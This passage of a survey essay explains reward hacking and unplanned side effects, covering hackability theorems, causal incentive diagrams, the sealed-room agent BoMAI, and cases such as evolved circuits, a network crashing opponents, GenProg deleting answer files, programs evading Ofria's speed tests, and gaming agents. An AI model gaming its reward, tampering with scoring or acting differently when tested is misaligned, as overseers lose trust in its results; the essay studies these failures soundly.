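The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. When there is 1 unit of computing and 9 of cooling, an extra unit of computing is worth about nine times as much as an extra unit of cooling, so telling the agent to maximize computing helps until the split is even. The designer must then stop the agent or give it a new objective. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might destroy a great deal of cooling for a negligible gain in computing, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

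More recently, Wang and Huang proved a similar result about evaluation. According to the summary in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), an agent that optimizes a finite set of measured qualities must under-invest in the qualities that are not measured.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

If leaving things out is dangerous, a designer might look for a proxy that leaves out only harmless details. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

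J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but makes the true outcome worse. A proxy is *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot can only clean each room or leave it uncleaned. Small changes in how much the owner values each room can change whether a proxy is hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 points together) above cleaning the kitchen.

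Even the attic-and-bedroom proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward function. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward function. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

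Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment of the kind they study, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The first kind of proxy is useless for choosing a policy, and the second doesn't simplify the true reward. The result applies to the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random.

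A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each policy therefore corresponds to a point whose coordinates are those frequencies. Policies with equal true reward lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different levels of reward are parallel. The proxy reward has its own set of parallel surfaces. If the two sets meet at an angle, then from any point in the interior of the region of possible policies, there is a direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. The only exception is when the surfaces are parallel and both rewards increase in the same direction, in which case they rank every policy identically.

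The theorem still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or to policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, some proxy is both informative and unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small, and it also counts good behaviour that the proxy fails to reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it is not a concern if the proxy would score that outcome poorly. Similarly, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is technically hackable, but a robot that maximizes it cleans at least two of the three rooms.

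*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's current behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is not hackable relative to a robot that flips a coin for each room, because that robot earns 1.5 points on average and the proxy's best policy earns at least 2.

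### How much optimization a proxy can take

A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still be hackable in Laidlaw's sense. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. It normally gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each, and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

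Across the model's normal answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88, so someone who checked a sample would probably trust the proxy. A model that learned to maximize the proxy would always give the third answer, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

Less optimization might have given a better result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that apply a proxy while a trained model is producing answers. A single setting controls how strongly these methods favour high proxy scores. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this setting is turned up. If it rises and then falls, the peak is called the hacking threshold. In the power example, the true reward also rises and then falls if the agent starts at 1 and 9, with the peak at the even split. Even with this theorem, a designer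 who can't measure true reward won't know when the agent has passed a turning point.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the safe amount of optimization to how much the designer has told the agent, measured in bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and people would do better with an agent that ignored the proxy. A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, shows that under a mild condition, for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which an agent of limited capability improves on present performance. A designer would still have to find that proxy and a suitable capability limit.

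### Reading incentives from a diagram

Hackability is a property of whole policies, so it doesn't show which part of the world an agent would interfere with. Everitt and Hutter use cause-and-effect diagrams, called *causal influence diagrams*, that can help identify that part. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, and circles represent everything else. For the scheduler in the server room, one chain of arrows runs from the job schedule to the heat in the rack, then to the other teams' jobs, the number of free servers and finally the points.

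*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as having an incentive over a variable if the agent would get more reward if it could set that variable at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that this definition is too broad, because it gives a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even when the program has no way to bring one about. The paper proposes a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive*.

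The narrower definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable, X. Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made some other decision d. Let U(X_d) be the reward if the agent behaves as usual but X takes the value X_d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U(X_d) differ from that of the ordinary reward U.

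In the server room, the best policy bunches the heavy jobs together and earns an expected 105 points. To test whether the agent has an incentive over heat, we keep the bunched schedule but give the rack the temperature it would have had under ordinary scheduling. The servers no longer slow down, the safety system does not affect the other teams, and the agent earns 80 points. Because 80 differs from 105, the agent has an incentive over the heat. The same test confirms that the box-moving robot has no incentive over the vase. Everitt, Carey and colleagues state that their definition leaves out side effects of this kind, even if every optimal policy causes them.

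An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable X only if the causal diagram contains a chain of arrows from the agent's decision through X to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a chain, some choice of probabilities and rewards creates the incentive, although the actual ones may not. Everitt and Hutter therefore caution that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can never prove that one exists.

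Designers can use this to change the objective. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions, perhaps by provoking strong emotions that make clicks more predictable. The designers could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then bring no reward, as long as the model's predictions reflect the original user and not the effects of earlier posts. Similarly, a designer could score the scheduler on a simulated cluster where the other teams' jobs always keep running.

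The method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it handles changing causal relationships poorly. Its most important limit for unplanned effects is that designers can only draw the causal relationships they know about. A designer who doesn't realize that heat can shut down other teams' jobs will leave out that arrow, and the diagram will wrongly show that the scheduler has no incentive to overheat the rack. Adding a circle for "everything else in the building" avoids this error, but the designer can then no longer use the diagram to rule out the incentive.

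### A boxed agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design a setting whose diagram has no causal chain from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is pursuing. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door unlocks, and the agent receives no reward for any remaining steps.

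A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), sets out the reasoning:

1. The agent chooses actions only to increase reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, all the rewards for that episode have already been given.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't help it gain any of them.

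The agent could still persuade the operator to do something after leaving the sealed room, but it would gain nothing, because the room delays every outside effect until it is too late to affect the agent's reward. A short horizon alone is not enough, since the scheduler gains reward from overheating within a single day.

The agent also has to learn that it can't increase its reward by affecting the outside world. BoMAI considers a vast set of models of its surroundings, updates their probabilities as it gets evidence, and plans with the most probable one. A human mentor occasionally chooses its actions for an episode, but does so less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

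Two models can fit all of an agent's experience equally well, one in which reward is what the operator types and another in which it is what a particular memory cell in the computer holds. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the cell. This is the same ambiguity as in Cohen's example of the magic box.

The design penalizes memory use to favour the safer kind of model. A model that needs ℓ memory cells to simulate an episode gets a starting probability proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world keeps changing during the episode should need extra cells to track it. If β is 0.1, three extra cells reduce its starting probability by a factor of 1,000. According to the theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only models in which reward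 never depends on the agent's influence over the outside world.

This guarantee requires several assumptions:

- **The truth is among the agent's models.** The set of models must therefore be so large that the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over, and nobody could build it.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any accurate model with a profitable route through the outside world must use more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compare successful agents on ten standard control tasks and find that larger environments tended to need larger neural networks.
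- **Nothing gets out of the room during an episode.** Their proposed room is a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, separated by near-vacuums, with a metal cage to block radio signals.
- **The computer has not been tampered with.** Cohen and colleagues mention this only briefly, as an assumption common to all results in computer science.

The guarantee also applies only eventually. For the early period, they argue informally that the agent would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door is open, well before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

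The paper treats heat as a way for information to escape. The operator might send a message by passing a precise amount of heat through the chamber's support, so the paper proposes weakening such signals and masking the rest with random noise. An overheated computer is a different problem, because the heat acts inside the room during the episode. If heat from heavy computation corrupted the memory cell that stores the reward, the agent's score could change before anyone opened the door. The computer would then no longer be running the algorithm that the theorem describes, even though no one had tampered with it, so this kind of fault may fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Even when the computer works perfectly, the argument rules out only the incentive to affect the outside world, and the agent may still have reasons to influence things inside the room.

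### Whether an agent finds the better-scoring policy

Most of these results assume that the agent is good at finding high rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it maximizes the proxy. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. BoMAI's hypotheses include the true model of the world from the start. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how training proceeds, so their theorem establishes only that a better-scoring but worse policy exists, which they note is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur.

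Training may never try the policy in question. In the example with three answers, if the model generates 100 answers as it normally would, there is about a 13 per cent chance that none of them is the one that maximizes the proxy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, the kind of training to which Turner limited his argument. With these methods, training can also stall near a poor answer whose proxy score is above the model's current average but below the best answer's. The paper treats this as an obstacle to reaching good answers, but it could presumably also delay a model on its way to a harmful answer with the highest proxy score.

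Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weigh hackability by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. That probability can vary widely in the server room. Suppose an untrained scheduler assigns each of its eight heavy jobs to a rack at random, and a rack overheats only if it gets all eight. This happens about once in 128 days with two racks, but about once in ten million days with ten. The agent also gets no partial reward for putting seven jobs together, which might have led it gradually to eight. Overheating could be worth the same 105 points in both cases, but the agent would probably discover it by trial and error only with two racks.

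## Evolved circuits and simulated agents that used unplanned effects

Recorded cases show that a search can find a side effect that raises its score. Many of the older cases come from *evolutionary algorithms*, which imitate breeding. The algorithm starts with a population of random designs, tests each one and gives it a score, called its *fitness*. It then makes a new generation from the better designs, adding small random changes and often mixing parts of two parents. Fitness has the same role as reward in reinforcement learning, and like most rewards it is a proxy for what the designer wants.

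### A tone detector tied to its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it, which took 1,800 bits to configure. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit had no clock or outside components to help it measure such long intervals, and many people thought the task was impossible.

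Each generation had 50 configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top configuration expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Each offspring had an average of 2.7 random mutations. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

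The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the best circuit made no visible mistakes. In between, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The chip's makers intended its transistors to settle at 0 or 1, but the score didn't require this, so the search could use anything the transistors did between those two states.

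To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that didn't hurt performance. This left a working circuit of 32 cells. A few of them had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. His procedure is close to an ideal test for an exploited side effect, because he blocked the effect, left the rest of the circuit unchanged, and saw the score fall.

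The circuit was less fragile than some retellings suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had been exposed to during evolution and made occasional errors when he heated it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. A further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

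Thompson's circuit shows that a search can build a physical effect into its solution even when the people involved haven't described that effect and can't fully explain it afterwards. This is not specification gaming, because Thompson wanted the search to use the chip's physics and the circuit performed its task.

### An oscillator that received radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar experiment in which the search defeated its purpose. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal of its own, with a frequency of 25 kHz. He connected ten transistors to a board of software-controlled switches and left out the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing. The score was

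fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so it rewards a steady signal. The last bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target.

Layzell gave points for output strength even if the output was only noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and without partial credit the search had nothing to improve on. He also gave no frequency points below 60 Hz, so that a circuit couldn't earn them by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

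Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had blocked the one stray signal he thought of, but not these. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial.

Unlike the overheating scheduler, the radio circuits didn't cause the effect they used. The PCs were already emitting signals, which reached the circuits through a side channel. The experiment is therefore evidence that a system can discover such effects, but it doesn't show one changing its surroundings for gain.

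Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. One used the oscilloscope that was measuring it as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged the instrument. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search could exploit any physical characteristic that affects the circuit's behaviour, whether in the circuit's own components or anywhere in its surroundings.

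They also argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to specify in advance every way a circuit can interact with its surroundings. This is right about radio waves, but software can also have effects its programmers never considered.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most wrote conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. According to Lehman and colleagues, the way the network encoded moves let it choose squares extremely far from the centre. When it did, its opponents enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Evolution favoured networks that played such a move immediately, because it won many games.

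The account doesn't give the actual distances, but an opponent that stored the whole board as a square grid, with one byte per square, would need about a terabyte to include a move a million rows and a million columns away. If the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, the same move would have just wasted the player's turn.

This is the older case that most closely fits the definition of an exploited side effect. The network made a legal move that changed something outside the game, and that change produced the win. The case is also a real counterpart to Gwern Branwen's hypothetical chess program, though here the memory shortage removed the opponent instead of improving the winner's search.

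Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, it scored candidates by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many broken candidates suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so every other candidate benefited too. The deletion disabled the scoring, which makes this case closer to reward tampering than the tic-tac-toe move.

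Researchers who found such loopholes could usually close them, though it sometimes took several attempts. GenProg did go on to produce properly repaired programs. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying programs, wanted to stop his programs from copying themselves any faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the fixed inputs used in the test. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring each lineage continuously and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

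### A boat race and a motorway

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way.

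The boat-racing agent exploited the scoring rule rather than a side effect, although it is often cited alongside the evolved circuits. The fires and collisions earned no points, so the agent would have had just as much reason to circle if the boats had been fireproof.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse under a flawed reward. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the result with a separate "true" reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

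The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, Pan and colleagues saw what they call a *phase transition*, a size at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply.

In the clearest example, an agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway with a slip road, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to make room.

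Suppose 20 cars average 20 metres per second when one of them merges (the numbers are invented). If that car stops and the other 19 speed up to 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the passengers in the stopped car make no progress. Like the scheduler that overheats a rack, the agent gains by removing a competitor for a shared resource.

Other increases in capability could also lower the true reward. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training under one proxy first raised the true reward, then lowered it. Some Riverraid agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. Their proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, so a frozen plane scored very well.

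The sudden changes would be hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller models. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score about 50. Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward wouldn't have been enough either, because that correlation was positive in most of the cases where the agent's behaviour went wrong.

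How much harm these results show depends on the true reward that Pan and colleagues chose. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward penalizes the political damage from acting before the danger is visible. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but did worse on the true reward because the treatment cost more. Someone who weighed these factors differently might prefer the larger networks in both tasks.

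### Why the search needs no model of the world

The evolved systems did not need to represent what they exploited. A circuit of ten transistors has no representation of a PC, and nothing in the tic-tac-toe account suggests that the network had any information about its opponents' memory. A random change produced the effect, the score went up, and the algorithm made more designs like that one. In reinforcement learning, the variation comes from the agent trying different actions, but the process is otherwise much the same.

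Selection can favour an unplanned effect even if it improves the score only very slightly. Under Thompson's rule, a circuit's expected number of offspring depended on its rank, so the best circuit had the same advantage whether it led by a lot or a little. A faint electrical interaction between neighbouring cells could raise a circuit's rank if it improved the score by more than the measurement noise.

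The effect also has to recur while the search is running. Circuits can evolve to use the signal from a soldering iron if the iron is on during most of the tests, but this dependence becomes a weakness when someone switches the iron off. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that no design could depend on the peculiarities of one chip or its conditions. This would do little to stop designs from exploiting an effect that is present in every test, such as opponents that enlarge their boards to fit any move.

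Blind search is much worse at finding solutions that earn reward only when every step is in place. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements went unrewarded. Layzell had to reward signal strength for a similar reason. Designers often add such intermediate rewards to make a task learnable, but the search can then exploit them. Layzell's reward for signal strength favoured circuits that amplified whatever they received. Krakovna and colleagues give the same explanation for the boat race, where points meant to guide the player along the course made circling the best strategy.

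AlphaEvolve, a more recent evolutionary system, uses a language model instead of random changes to rewrite the better programs in each generation. The model draws on the logic of the parent program and on advice from the user, so the search can make larger and more sensible jumps. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it still found loopholes in the code that scored its answers. Better variation makes it easier to reach good solutions, and presumably also elaborate exploits that random mutation would miss.

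These experiments support the claim, which Alex Turner accepts, that training favours whatever has raised the score. They provide little evidence on his question of whether a trained agent would pursue reward by a method it had never tried.

### Why the collected cases give no rate

Researchers publish accounts like these because they are surprising, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions and printed 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. They suggest that future work survey how common such surprises are. However, a researcher whose experiment goes wrong in this way usually fixes the bug and publishes only the final run, so many cases go unreported and the behaviour looks rarer than it is.

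Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, began the best-known list of specification gaming examples in 2018. She combined several earlier lists, including the anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues, and invited people to submit more through an online form. She checked whether each submission fitted the definition of specification gaming or was merely surprising. The list had about 30 entries when first published, and Krakovna and colleagues put it at around 60 in April 2020.

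The list can't show how often gaming happens, because nobody submits the searches in which it didn't. The entries also don't all count the same thing, since one may record a single odd run and another a behaviour that appeared whenever anyone trained an agent on that task. The growth from 30 entries to 60 could reflect more gaming, more experiments or more people who had heard of the list.

The controlled experiments don't establish a rate either. Pan and colleagues designed all nine of their rewards to be flawed, so their five failures out of nine depend on the flaws they chose and don't show how often the rewards engineers normally write would fail. Bird and Layzell report how many runs produced working oscillators, but not how many produced radios. Researchers have measured rates mainly for language models, where they can run the same test many times.

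The exploits brought reward quickly. The distant tic-tac-toe move did so within the same game, and the boat collected points on every lap. None of these exploits required an agent to give up reward for a long time while it prepared, as a plan to take control of its own reward signal might.

These systems also did little damage. The harm was mostly lost matches, deleted test files and researchers' lost time, and OpenAI calls its boat's behavior "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. Thompson's experiment, the most physical of them, did little damage partly because of its equipment. He notes that no configuration of the chip's cells could damage it, since its internal connections carry signals in only one direction and two outputs can never be joined. He could therefore let the algorithm try any string of 1,800 bits without checking it first.

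## Whether software can overheat or damage its own hardware

Unlike Thompson's chip, ordinary computers have no built-in guarantee against damage. They rely on layers of protection, which usually slow the computer or switch it off when it gets too hot.

### How computation becomes heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat. In a processor, much of it goes into switching transistors between 0 and 1, which takes a power of roughly

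P = a × C × V² × f.

Here, a is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the circuit's capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A demanding program raises a by keeping more of the chip busy, so an agent can heat a chip just by running computations it is permitted to run.

A chip's temperature rises until the chip loses heat as fast as it produces it. Suppose a chip runs half a degree Celsius hotter than the surrounding air for each watt it uses. At 100 watts, it would settle 50°C above the air temperature, which is 72°C in a room at 22°C. In air at 50°C, it would reach 100°C, which is about the limit for many processors.

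A processor *throttles*, or slows itself down, when it nears its temperature limit. A lower frequency also allows a lower voltage, and reducing both by 20 per cent nearly halves the heat (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the temperature keeps rising, a protective circuit cuts the power. This circuit normally works without the operating system, so a busy program can't delay it. Firmware, the basic software built into a device, also caps the power that a processor or graphics card draws. The chillers that cool a data centre have their own controllers, which programs on the servers normally don't have permission to change.

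The cells in memory chips leak charge, so the computer has to keep rewriting them, and more often when the chips are hot. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interval between rewrites for current DDR5 memory as 32 milliseconds, or 16 milliseconds above 85°C.

Throttling and shut-off slow or stop the hot machine, so an agent whose own jobs overheat a server will usually finish less work. The scheduler in the invented example gained reward only because the room's safety system shut down other teams' jobs. Another agent could gain reward from overheating hardware if the protection slows or stops someone else's work, or if its reward rises when machines slow down.

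### Software that has damaged equipment

In 2021, some graphics cards broke while their owners played a test version of New World, an online game from Amazon. The game did not limit how many frames it drew each second. Notebookcheck reports a theory from the magazine PCWorld that the rate jumped from 100 to over 800 when a player switched to a menu, causing a voltage spike. Amazon soon added a limit.

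RTX 3090s made by EVGA drew the most attention. PC Gamer's *EVGA explains why some of its RTX 3090s were blowing up* reports that about two dozen cards died, significantly less than 1 per cent of those EVGA had sold. That percentage includes cards that never ran the game, so the risk to a player was higher than it suggests. EVGA X-rayed the dead cards, all from early production in 2020, and found poor soldering around the transistors that regulate their power.

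Many people had blamed the fan controller because monitoring programs showed it as not working. According to TechSpot, EVGA found that the controller was fine and that electrical noise had caused the false readings. Wccftech's *Poor PCB Soldering Design Impacted EVGA’s GeForce RTX 3090 Graphics Cards* quotes a company spokesman who ruled out any connection with the fans. EVGA did not explain exactly how the game overloaded the faulty joints.

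The game only drew pictures, which is what graphics cards are for, so ordinary software can destroy a part that has a hidden defect. The weak point was in the power circuitry, where a temperature limit on the main processor might not have helped.

*Rowhammer* is a fault in which software corrupts data without damaging the hardware. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row often enough before the computer rewrites its neighbours, it can flip bits in rows it never accessed. Bostancı and colleagues say that chips become more vulnerable as manufacturers pack the cells more densely. The lecture slides *Side-Channel Security* (Juffinger, 2025) report that 85 per cent of the memory was affected in one set of tests and, even with active countermeasures, more than 90 per cent in another.

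The DDR5 standard includes optional defences that can rewrite threatened memory rows before their bits flip. Other programs may have to wait for the memory while this happens, so one program's permitted actions can slow down others even when the defence works as intended.

Rowhammer came up earlier as a possible way for a sealed program to improvise a clock. It is less promising as a source of reward, because the flipped bit would have to affect the score. Most flips would presumably do nothing useful or crash a program. Flipping a bit in the stored score itself would be a form of reward tampering.

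The best-known case of software damaging industrial equipment is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

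Stuxnet shows that software can physically destroy machines when it controls both the equipment and the readings people use to supervise it. But its makers intended the damage and knew the plant in detail. A learning agent would be unlikely to find such a long series of steps by trial and error.

### Agents that control the cooling

A scheduler can affect temperature only through the work it assigns, but some learning systems control the cooling directly. The savings can be large, because cooling typically takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

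In 2016, Google began using an AI system to recommend data centre cooling settings, and later let it apply them directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system, which collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chooses the actions that should use the least energy while satisfying safety constraints.

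Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system estimates its own uncertainty and discards low-confidence actions. The chosen actions must satisfy a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the plant's local control system checks them again against its own list. Monitoring continues after the actions take effect. If the system breaks a constraint, the plant switches automatically but gradually to a neutral state. The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication, conventional rules are available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

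Energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range. The system still surprised its operators by using winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This use of the weather was unplanned, but people happened to like it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. Either way, the system chooses actions by their predicted score, so Turner's objection about reward-seeking doesn't apply to it.

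Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar algorithm in two commercial buildings. The reward was simply the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Everything else that mattered went into 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on what the sensors should read. The agent considered about 100,000 permitted actions at a time and discarded any for which

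predicted reading + α × uncertainty > limit,

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the limit is 25°C, the prediction is 24.2, the uncertainty is 0.5 and α is 2. The left side is 25.2, so the agent rejects the action even though it would probably be fine. From the remaining actions, it usually took the one with the best energy score. It saved 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other, and met the sensor limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

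Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they found it very hard to get people to name a penalty for each kind of violation. The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. Controlling a real cooling plant therefore raised the same problem as the example of the robot and the vase.

Zhan and colleagues tested a more recent system, which controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It reduced the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent compared with the conventional controllers, with no temperature violations in over 2,000 hours.

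*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) warns that a bad cooling policy could overheat devices and interrupt critical services, and that the risk is greatest when an agent first explores on real equipment. One agent avoided that stage by training entirely on past records. It was also penalized for straying far from the actions in those records, which made it less likely to learn strange behavior.

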